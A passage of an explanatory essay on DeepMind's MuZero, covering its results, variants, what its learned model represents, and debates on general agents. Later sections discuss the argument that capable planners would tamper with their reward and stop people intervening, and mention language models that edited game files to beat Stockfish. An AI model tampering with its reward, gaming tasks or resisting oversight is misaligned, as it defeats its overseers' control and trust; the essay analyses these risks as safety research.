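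Schrittwieser and colleagues also used some knowledge of the rules when they designed MuZero's input. AlphaZero receives the last eight chess positions, but they gave MuZero the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after 100 plies without a capture or a pawn move. MuZero still had to learn how this rule affects the value of a position.

### Results in Go, chess and shogi

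Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each game.

| | Each board game | Each Atari game |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Training batches | 1 million, with 2,048 samples each | 1 million, with 1,024 samples each |
| TPUs for playing games | 1,000 | 32 |
| TPUs for training | 16 | 8 |
| Main comparison | AlphaZero | R2D2 |

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. These results come from fast games, with 800 simulations or about a tenth of a second per move. MuZero used a somewhat smaller network than AlphaZero for each new position in the tree. The researchers suggest that MuZero may have played better Go despite its smaller network because each pass through its dynamics network builds on the previous one, whereas AlphaZero's network analyses every board from scratch.

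Having to learn the rules seems to be a bigger handicap in chess than in Go. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) report in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero learns faster than MuZero in chess, while MuZero learns faster in Go. They don't explain the difference, but it may be because a chess move has more complicated effects than placing a stone.

A learned model might be good enough for short searches but fail in longer ones. To test this, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the finished Go programs more time per move. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches in training. DeepMind's announcement reports results up to 50 seconds per move, by which point MuZero had gained more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the difference between a strong amateur and the best professional.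 The result is better than one might have expected, because training had checked the model only five steps ahead.

### Results in Atari games

Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.72 points, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864. MuZero therefore beats random play by 862.28 points and the human tester beats it by 28.75, which gives MuZero a normalised score of 862.28 / 28.75, or about 2,999%.

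The strongest earlier program was R2D2, which learns how good each action is without using a model or search. Across the 57 games, MuZero had a median score of 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, and did better in 42 of them. The mean scores differ more, at 4,999% and 4,025%, but a few extreme games dominate them. MuZero used 20 billion frames of play per game and R2D2 used 37.5 billion. At the console's 60 frames per second, 20 billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play.

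MuZero also beat SimPLe, an earlier program that planned by predicting screens, in every game where both had scores. The win is less impressive because SimPLe learned from only 400,000 screens.

In six games, MuZero scored less than the human tester.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | R2D2 | MuZero | MuZero, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 | 0% |
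| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 | 22% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 | −11% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 | −101% |

MuZero was also below human level in the same six games when the researchers started them from situations in human play. Most of these games give rewards only rarely. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. If no training game scores a point, every reward and value in the training data is 0. The networks then learn to predict 0 for everything, which gives the search no basis for choosing one action over another. MuZero scored nothing in any of its 1,000 evaluation games of Montezuma's Revenge. In Skiing, the problem is probably delay, because missed gates are penalized only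 at the end of the run. With a discount of 0.997, a penalty that comes 1,000 decisions later has only about 5% of its full weight.

Scores in individual games are also less certain than they look in the results tables. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, ten repeated training runs on Q*bert averaged 237,394 points with a standard deviation of 193,266, while the main table lists MuZero's score as 72,276.

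Search matters much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero's Atari scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to a less accurate model. The program still did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's choice.

The search may matter more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with one like R2D2's and removed the search. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But in *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with a program that learns a model during training and never searches deeply. Much of the benefit in these games may therefore come from learning to predict what follows from an action, whether or not the program uses those predictions in a long search.

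### Reanalyze

A stored game contains the observations, actions and rewards, and the visit shares from the searches run during play. The observations and rewards stay correct, but the visit shares go out of date because the networks keep improving, so a new search from the same position would usually give better ones. *MuZero Reanalyze* runs that new search and uses its visit shares as the training target. It can do this without playing new games because the search needs only the stored observations and the learned model.

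In the 2019 version, these fresh targets made up 80% of the policy updates, though DeepMind gave the figure as 90% in its announcement. The program also used each stored position about 20 times as often as standard MuZero did. With 200 million screens per game, a hundredth of the usual amount, it reached a median score of 731%. LASER, the best earlier program using that little data, reached 431%.

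In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) varied the share of reanalysed data while keeping total computation constant. The median score was 1,332% with 2 billion screens, 1,006% with 200 million and 127% with 20 million. Reanalysis can therefore make up for much, but not all, of the missing data.

At 100%, the program never plays during training. This version, *MuZero Unplugged*, learned from recorded games of an older program, DQN, in 46 Atari games. Its median score was 265%, compared with 54% for the same kind of network trained only to imitate the recorded actions, and it matched or beat DQN in 44 of the games. So a program can learn a model and a way of playing without trying any action itself.

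One risk of recorded data is that some actions may never appear in it. The model then has no evidence about their rewards, and the program can't try them to find out. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) argues that limited data, chance events and short computing times can all cause problems for MuZero Unplugged. Its alternative, which uses the model to look only one step ahead, scored 43% higher on the Atari recordings and needed 1 hour to reach a level that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours. A shorter look-ahead may be better when the model is inaccurate.

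### Variants that remove MuZero's restrictions

MuZero's search gives every possible action its own branch. That works for the 362 moves in Go, but a simulated humanoid with 21 joints would have about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible actions even if each joint had only five settings. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes Sampled MuZero, which draws a small random sample of actions from the policy and searches only those. The sample already favors likely actions, so the search corrects their probabilities to avoid counting this preference twice. In Go, a version that searched 50 sampled moves per position came close to the strength of one that considered all 362. The same method learned to control a humanoid body with 56 dimensions of movement.

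MuZero's dynamics network returns a single next state for each action, so it can't model a game with dice properly. A backgammon player can choose a different reply to each roll, but a model with only one future can't represent those choices. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. One network predicts the situation after the player's action but before the dice fall. Another gives a probability for each chance outcome, and the search samples from these outcomes. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program, with a much smaller search. Its model also learned to use 21 chance outcomes, which is the number of different rolls of two dice.

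MuZero's training relies on the search improving on the policy, which can fail if the search runs very few simulations per move. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, and whose policy probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that tries the two most likely actions gets 0, so training on its choice makes the policy worse.

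Their program, Gumbel MuZero, chooses which actions to try by adding random numbers to the policy's scores, then uses the same random numbers and the values it finds to make the final choice. The researchers prove that this is at least as good as the policy on average if the values are correct. On a small 9 × 9 Go board, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2 simulations per move, while the standard version failed to learn with 16 or fewer.

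MuZero needs large amounts of experience. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, point out that rewards, values and policies give the dynamics network little information to learn from, especially when rewards are rare. Their program, EfficientZero, adds a loss that penalizes differences between each predicted latent state and the one that the representation network computes from the real next screen. This restores part of the requirement that MuZero had dropped, though the latent state still doesn't have to reproduce the screen.

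EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame in which the point will be lost. A third change corrects value targets from old games that the current program would have played differently. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero reached an average of 194% and a median of 109% of human performance on a set of 26 Atari games. DQN needed 500 times as much data for similar scores.

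*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control, such as moving simulated robots. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still listed it as the best program on that Atari test. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 with a model that represents a scene as separate objects.

MuZero trains a separate set of networks for each game. *UniZero* (2024) replaces MuZero's step-by-step dynamics network with a transformer and trains a single model on all 26 games of the Atari test, with results comparable to those of models trained separately on each game. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) develops this into ScaleZero and tests it on Atari games, simulated robots and text adventures.

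MuZero's search computes each latent state from the previous one, so it must work through a line of play one position at a time. *TransZero* (2025) instead uses a transformer to expand several parts of the tree in parallel.

MuZero wasn't designed for games with hidden information, such as poker. Looking ahead is harder in these games because the best action depends on what the opponent might know as well as on the actual situation. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) introduces a method for learning a model of such games and searching with it. The method groups similar situations to keep the search manageable, but so far it covers only two-player games without chance events. These include Stratego, where players can't see the ranks of the enemy's pieces, but not poker, where the deal is random.

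The theory is less developed than the programs. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for mathematical guarantees that MuZero's way of learning latent states works in linear systems with random noise, which are much simpler than chess or an Atari game.

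## What the learned model represents and which limits it changes

MuZero's training never compares a latent state with the real position, so its model can differ from the game in any way that leaves its predictions intact. How far a model can differ without doing harm is a mathematical question, but researchers have had to examine the trained model directly to measure how far MuZero's differs.

### Value equivalence

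A model can give the right values for planning without getting the next position right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Take a policy and a function v that gives every state a number. Looking one step ahead from state s gives the estimate

T[v](s) = average of (r + γ · v(s′))

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the next state. The average is over the policy's possible actions and any chance events. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same estimate in every state for every policy and function in those sets.

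Suppose the policy's move from state A scores 1 point and leads to state B, to which v assigns a value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate for A is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A faulty model in which the move leads to state C gives the same estimate if v also assigns 5 to C. The error is harmless as long as the program uses only v. With a second function that assigns 5 to B and 7 to C, the faulty model's estimate is 7.3 instead of the correct 5.5.

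Each new policy or function can rule out more models, until only the exact model is left. Grimm and colleagues calculated how fast this happens. In a game with 100 states and 4 actions, a full description of what each action does has 99 × 100 × 4 = 39,600 free numbers. Correct estimates for 4 policies and 50 functions, all sufficiently different, leave at most 100 × (400 − 4 × 50) = 20,000 of them free. With the same 4 policies and 100 sufficiently different functions, none are free.

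The freedom is useful when a model is too small to describe everything. Grimm and colleagues recorded random actions in simple test problems, such as moving through a grid of four rooms, and used the data to train one kind of model to predict the next state as accurately as possible and another for value equivalence. Policies planned with the value-equivalent models generally did better, especially when the models were very restricted.

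The later *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakens the requirement so that a model only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many different models can do this for all possible policies at once, and an optimal plan in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. One such model of the four rooms includes many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, but its errors cancel out, so every policy has exactly the same value in both.

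That guarantee requires correct values for every policy that always picks the same action in the same state, which is much more than MuZero is trained to provide. Grimm and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of MuZero's loss, that reducing it also limits the model's error for one policy, the one that produced the training games. If a different policy is best, the model may undervalue it and the search may miss it. They tried to narrow this gap by also training the model on the values of stored earlier policies, which brought a small but significant improvement across the 57 Atari games.

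*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that training with a loss like MuZero's can produce wrong values when the model draws random outcomes, even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The game and the model toss separate coins, and the loss compares the value of the model's state with the value of the game's. Correct values of 0 and 10 produce a squared error of 100 whenever the coins disagree, or 50 on average. If the network values both states at 5, the error is always 25, so training pushes the network toward the wrong values. The original MuZero doesn't have this problem because its model returns a single next state for each action.

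### Boards and screens decoded from latent states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder to small versions of MuZero. The decoder is a network that turns latent states back into boards or screens. They trained these versions on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (won by placing five stones in a row) and three Atari games. The decoder had little effect on playing strength in most of the games. In Go, for example, the version with a decoder was rated 1,089, against 1,000 for the one without.

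The researchers then ran the model forward along recorded games and compared the decoded pictures with the real ones.

| Game | Decoded pictures | Strength with thousands of simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | Accurate for a few steps, blurred after 20 | Higher |
| Gomoku | The same, with some wrong stones even before any look-ahead | Higher |
| Pong | Ball blurred | Unchanged |
| Breakout | Ball missing, paddle and bricks blurred | Lower |
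| Ms. Pac-Man | Moving figures blurred | Lower |

Errors grew with the length of the look-ahead in all five games, but more slowly in the board games. Decoding also worked less well for positions from the earliest training games, which were no longer used in training by the end. In Atari, the decoded pictures became badly inaccurate once the look-ahead exceeded the five steps used in training.

In one search tree from Gomoku, the search broke the rules by placing a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded board became blurry. In another branch, the search continued after Black had won, until White also had five in a row, but the model still valued the position as a win for Black. Across 500 games, such values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. MuZero's training on finished games had therefore largely worked, although the search had no rule for stopping when a game ended.

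Guei and colleagues also examined why the search still works with a flawed model. In Go, the value forecasts deep in the tree were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an average over 15 or 30 steps had a much smaller error than a single forecast. In Gomoku and Pong, averaging helped less, but the errors levelled off.

These pictures may misrepresent what ordinary MuZero's latent states contain. The training loss for the whole program included the decoder's errors, so training favored latent states that recorded the board. Ordinary MuZero's loss has no such term. An object's absence from a picture is also only weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. The ball is missing from the Breakout pictures, but the program averaged 359 points, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out probably added very little to the decoder's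 error.

Models trained to predict whole screens should be more likely to keep such details. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could read object positions and the score from the models' internal numbers. When Zhang shifted those numbers in the direction a probe had identified, the models' predictions changed to match, so the models were using the information.

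### Accuracy on unfamiliar play

A blurred picture matters only if it leads to wrong values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the values directly in 30 MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a series of actions from a given state, it compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the same actions earned in the real game.

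For the actions MuZero itself would choose, the model's short-range predictions were almost exact, but the error grew with each further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps covered in training. He et al. conclude that the model isn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated its data.

The researchers next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (2⁸ = 256) and every sequence of four in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search won't find a strong plan if the model's estimate of its value is too low.

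To see the effect on planning, the researchers ran the search with and without the learned policy guiding it. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the outcome depended mainly on the model.

| Search in the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | Works to some degree, far worse than with the real rules | Fails completely | Fails completely |
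| With the policy | Better than the policy alone | Better than the policy alone | No better than the policy alone |

Even where the guided search helped, it helped much less than the same search using the real rules. In MuZero, as in AlphaZero, the policy saves time by skipping moves that look poor. It also keeps the search close to moves that resemble the training games, where the model is accurate. He et al. confirmed this second effect in Cart Pole, where the model's errors along the searched lines were smaller with the policy than without it.

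These are small problems, and MuZero doesn't normally use the modified search. In full-size Go, MuZero searched as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the exact rules, even when the searches were a hundred times longer than those in training. The two results are compatible because the policy guided those long Go searches throughout.

Newer programs have a similar weakness. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three programs other than MuZero on simple control tasks, including Cart Pole. It ran each model forward through a recorded series of actions and compared the latent states the model predicted with those it computed from the real observations. Two of the programs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps. TD-MPC2's training loss belongs to the same family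 as MuZero's. In Cart Pole, the predictions of models that worked from images became inaccurate within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recovered the positions of objects from the latent states more accurately than their velocities. An error in a falling pole's velocity soon leads to an error in its predicted position. Part of the gap may come from the test, because the recorded actions were random, and He and colleagues had found that a learned model is least reliable for actions its own program would rarely take.

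### What planning contributes

If the model is this unreliable, most of MuZero's strength might come from something other than looking ahead during play. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of the search: supplying training targets for the policy, choosing moves in training games, and choosing moves when the finished program plays. They tested combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9 × 9 Go, three simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with ten training runs per task. In the table, 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full program.

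| Where the program uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Moves in training games | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and moves in play | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore comes during training. In a direct comparison on seven of the tasks, searching during play added 7.4 percentage points. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm), which both depended heavily on search during play.

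Training with search trees limited to two steps gave nearly the full benefit in most tasks and reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that MuZero learned an effective policy in Ms. Pac-Man with only 6 simulations per move, too few to try each of the 8 actions once.

When the program searched longer during play, using 625 simulations per move, its median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, probably because errors in the learned model added up. Replacing that model with the real simulator removed those errors but raised the median score by only about 2 points, so model errors were not the main limit on the program's performance in these tasks.

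In another test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries all moves equally and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of this search try each action once, and the program then picks the one with the highest value. This did much worse than playing the policy's choice without searching, probably because the value network had seldom seen the results of moves the program rarely makes and gave some of them values that were far too high. A planner that compares many plans can easily favour one that its model or value network overrates.

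The researchers also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Even an exact model had limited benefit because the policy and value network guiding the search had been trained only on the original mazes.

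### AlphaZero and MuZero on the six limits

MuZero's model thus covers only positions similar to those that arise in its own play. This matters for safety because hand-coded rules confined the search of earlier engines to legal positions. The other limits on the engine are nearly the same in AlphaZero and MuZero.

| Limit | AlphaZero | MuZero | What sets it in MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A legal move | A legal move or a joystick action | Designers |
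| Observation | The board and its recent history | The same, or recent screens and actions | Designers |
| Model | The rules, as code | A network | Training on observations, actions and rewards |
| Objective | The result of one game | The result, or the discounted points in one episode | Designers |
| Computing resources | Fixed hardware and search limits | The same | Designers |
| Learning during use | None after training | None after training | Designers |

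Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's never uses the code that decides who has won, a difference the table's objective row doesn't show. If a programmer made delivering checkmate a loss, AlphaZero's search would avoid every checkmate it found, but MuZero's would keep favoring moves that lead to checkmate until the program had trained on enough games under the new rule.

Computing resources are no longer always fixed, either. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide how long an AlphaZero-style planner should search before each move, in games that keep running while it searches. The planner did better with this network than with any fixed search time in Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake and timed versions of Hex and Go. The program learned from reward how long to search, but it could choose only from a short list of options that the researchers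 wrote. The longest search on the Pac-Man list runs 128 simulations, which is far too few to fill a computer's memory, whereas the engine in Branwen's scenario does fill it.

The change to the model matters more, because nobody can list everything that MuZero's search can represent. A programmer can do this for AlphaZero by reading its rule code, which represents only the positions of the pieces. Researchers can use decoders and probes to check whether MuZero's model represents a particular thing, such as where the ball is, but they can miss anything they don't think to check.

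No one decides in advance what the learned model will contain. Training favours any information in the observations that helps predict rewards, values and search results. A camera pointed at the opponent could therefore expand what the search takes into account, though it would not have done so for Stockfish. The search could predict which moves tire the opponent and choose them for that reason, without any programmer intending it.

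The choice of observations partly determines what MuZero's search can represent, as the rule code did in earlier engines. DeepMind gave MuZero only boards or game screens as observations, which limited what its model could learn.

One reply to Omohundro is that a chess program can't, by definition, leave its search space. That reply depends on people specifying the space. People still write MuZero's list of actions, but its network learns what those actions lead to.

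### The argument that a capable planner will interfere with its reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that learned models make very capable systems likely to fail by intervening in how their reward is provided. The argument is about an agent that has to learn from experience what its reward depends on, and then plans to get more of it.

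They illustrate it with a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going in the world. A camera points at the display, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models explain all the agent's experience equally well, one in which the reward is the number on the box and one in which it is the number the camera records. The designers want the agent to act on the first model, but no ordinary observation favours it over the second.

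The agent can test the camera model by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it loses one step's reward while preparing the card. If the camera model is correct, the card adds 0.4 to the reward in each of the remaining 999 steps, or about 400 in total. The expected gain is therefore larger than the 0.6 lost as long as the agent gives the camera model a probability above 0.6/400, or 0.15%.

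If the card works, the agent has a reason to keep it in place and to stop anyone from removing it. Some small chance of interference would always remain, and more energy and equipment could reduce it further, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would compete with people for resources. This resembles Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, except that the robot starts with its goal, while this agent has to infer its goal from data that fit more than one goal.

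MuZero learns to predict reward and searches for actions that lead to more of it, which is the basic design in the argument. But the argument also depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, and most of them don't hold for a board game or an Atari emulator (a program that imitates the old console).

| Assumption | MuZero in a board game or Atari emulator |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | Fails: its model is reliable only near its own way of playing |
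| It weighs what it could learn from an experiment against the cost | Fails: it tries unusual moves through random noise and doesn't plan to learn |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the model that the designers intended | May hold, but makes no difference, because no move separates the two models |
| An experiment to tell the models apart is cheap | Fails: no such experiment is available |
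| Its actions are rich enough to make interference possible | Fails: it can only make legal moves or press joystick buttons |
| It can outdo people who try to stop it | Fails: it is superhuman only inside the game |

The emulator limits MuZero slightly less than a board game does, because the score is set by the game's software, and a bug might award points for something the game's makers never intended. If MuZero encountered such a bug in training, its model could learn to predict the points, and its search would favor actions that earn them. MuZero would be exploiting the bug through ordinary play, which doesn't require it to represent the computer running the game.

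Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target is an objection to the general argument's step from training on reward to pursuing reward. If nobody ever covers the camera in training, a network may learn a goal that concerns the box or something else entirely. The objection is weaker against planners, which Turner later exempted, and MuZero's search does explicitly add up predicted rewards. The remaining doubt is about the third assumption in the table, since it is unclear which of two equally good explanations a network would settle on.

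The experiments on MuZero suggest a different reply, which is that a learned model is unreliable for an action like covering the camera because the agent has never done anything like it. The policy would give the action a very low probability, so the search would rarely examine it, and even when it did, the model might not predict the higher reward. On this evidence, a system built like MuZero would have to cover the camera by chance before it could plan to do so.

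Cohen and colleagues' argument assumes an agent that can form good hypotheses about things it hasn't tried, as a person can predict what covering a camera will do without having done it. The argument therefore doesn't cover MuZero, which fails on unfamiliar actions, but it may cover a more capable planner. Cohen and colleagues also discuss designs that might avoid the problem, such as keeping an agent in a physically isolated room and giving it goals that concern only what happens before the room is opened. A board game with a fixed end and no outside connection is a crude version of that design.

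An agent can also learn about tampering without trying it in training. The language models that edited game files to beat Stockfish already had general knowledge about computers. MuZero has no such knowledge, because its networks learn only from playing the one game they are trained on.

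## Whether this line of engines leads to general agents

Fortune (2020) reported that DeepMind considered MuZero a big step toward AI that can handle complicated and uncertain real-world situations. MuZero learns its own model, but only for one game at a time, with actions and rewards that people have defined. A general agent would also have to act in situations that nobody had prepared for it. Improving these engines might produce such an agent, or people might have to build a different kind of system.

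### Why AlphaZero can't broaden its own goals

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that AlphaZero can't become a general agent by itself. They start from a standard philosophical account in which every action needs a belief and a desire. More accurate beliefs help an agent satisfy its desires but don't give it any desires. Like Dennett, they ascribe desires to a machine when this helps to predict its behaviour, and they don't claim that AlphaZero feels anything.

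They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, once the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, hunger leads to a desire for the salad. AlphaZero only "desires" to bring the pieces on a digital board into a winning position under the rules. If it desired to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. The number of situations alone doesn't make them diverse, since billions of chess positions are still very much alike.

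The argument has four premises:

1. To become more general, an agent needs more productive desires. Better beliefs aren't enough.
2. Experience can correct a belief, as when someone looks out of the window to see whether it is raining. Nothing outside the window can correct a wish for rain. New desires therefore come from existing ones or from an external influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
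3. A desire can't produce another that is more productive than itself. The desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the other way round.
4. AlphaZero's desires concern only the board.

AlphaZero therefore stays specialized no matter how well it plays. This argument opposes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 claim that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes.

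Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent on purpose. They also consider a machine that its makers mistake for a specialized one. Their "Iron Ore AI" desires to turn ore into pig iron and seems limited only because it knows so little. As it learns more, it discovers ore under people's homes. Jebari and Lundborg call building such a machine reckless and think it unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't argue this in detail.

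Premise 3 is almost true by definition, because it attributes everything that follows from the original desire to that desire. But the range of situations in which a desire can direct behaviour also depends on what the system knows and can do. Even with the same objective, an engine that searched with a perfect simulator of the room would choose moves partly for their effects on the opponent. Jebari and Lundborg avoid this problem by making the digital board and the rules part of the desire. Their "unproductive desire" therefore combines the engine's objective, its model and its list of moves, and the argument works for AlphaZero because people fixed all three.

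Jebari and Lundborg discuss a related objection from Linda Linsefors. A robot lawnmower acts in the real world, so it might learn that sticks get in its way and form a desire to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that such machines follow much more specific instructions than people imagine. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, follows something like "turn at a random angle after bumping into something" rather than desiring a clean room. This describes a simple vacuum cleaner well, but not MuZero, which compares plans by their predicted rewards and can take any route to a reward that its model and its actions allow.

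Another disagreement concerns a computer game that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in a book, in which a character rescues sheep and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark says a program trained on this game acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg say the program has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves scores best, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator. They may be right about a program that has only trained with one wolf in one maze. A program trained with many predators would probably avoid some new ones too, although only inside the game.

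### New goals from training

The most obvious reply is that training can give a system new desires. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that if desires came only from other desires, no AI could acquire its first one. A program that learns the video game StarCraft starts without any desires. After training, it desires to win, at least in the sense that AlphaZero does, because the training algorithm changed its weights, not because it derived this desire from an earlier one.

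Jebari and Lundborg could answer that a training algorithm is an external influence, which their argument allows. They treat natural selection this way, and add that computer versions of evolution are slow unless researchers guide them. But training is external only if "agent" means the network alone. If the agent includes the training algorithm, a single system starts without general agency and might develop it in a complex enough environment. Bostrom's example was an evolutionary search, which is a kind of training algorithm, so Jebari and Lundborg rule out less than Bostrom had suggested.

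The reply also objects to calling AlphaZero "superintelligent" at chess, on the grounds that a rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would then be superintelligent too. This is mostly a dispute about words, as is the question of whether an unproductive desire counts as a desire.

The paper omits systems that learn by imitating people, a more important gap that a commenter on the post pointed out. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict human-written text. People have very productive desires, and a network may predict their writing better if it learns how those desires lead to actions.

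A finished AlphaZero probably won't become a general agent by playing more games or searching for longer, because extra search only improves its choice among legal moves. This argument doesn't show what a similar training method would produce with broader data and a wider range of actions.

### General ability from many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether general ability requires a general agent. He describes AI systems as providers of services, such as translation or image recognition. People create new services through research and development, and AI can take over that work one task at a time. Once AI can also develop a service for any new task, the system as a whole has general ability. Agents may be among its many products, but no part of the system has to pursue goals across all those tasks.

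Translation is Drexler's main example. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and engineering. But if developers optimized it for quality and efficiency, it would apply this knowledge only to the text it was translating, and its task would end with that text. Drexler connects instrumental subgoals such as self-preservation with final goals that have no set limit in scope or time. In this view, a system with limited goals can be extremely intelligent and still have no use for such subgoals.

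Stockfish fits this description well. It receives a position, returns a move and stops, and volunteers improve it through a separate process. Drexler also noted in 2019 that automated search for better AI designs "requires human definition of search spaces", and expected people to keep defining new ones for some time.

In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than a single inscrutable agent. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes running large AI projects the way people run organizations. Competing models would suggest plans, people would choose among them with AI advice, specialized systems would do limited tasks, and other systems would check the results. The essay argues that a limited task gives an AI no reason to gather resources, because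 finishing on time and within budget means using fewer of them.

The experiments in which language models tampered with chess games count against part of Drexler's argument, because giving the models the limited task of winning one game didn't restrict the methods they considered. Drexler does list such behaviour among the real risks. He treats it as a problem for engineers and regulators, and proposes monitors and critics to catch it.

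Drexler's 2019 claim that general agents "offer no compelling value" looks weaker now. He expected systems with broad abilities to coordinate narrower ones. Instead, a single language model can translate, write programs and plan a project, and people find it convenient to give it a long task with few instructions. Many agents built on these models still work as Drexler described, on one assignment at a time with people reviewing the results. But developers and users choose this arrangement, and the same model can run with much less supervision.

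### Planners that learn from experience

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to be closer to MuZero than to language models. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes thinks language models will stop improving before they become truly dangerous. Byrnes sees the real threat as a later generation of "brain-like" AI based on *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well things will go. These parts resemble the policy and value in AlphaZero and MuZero.

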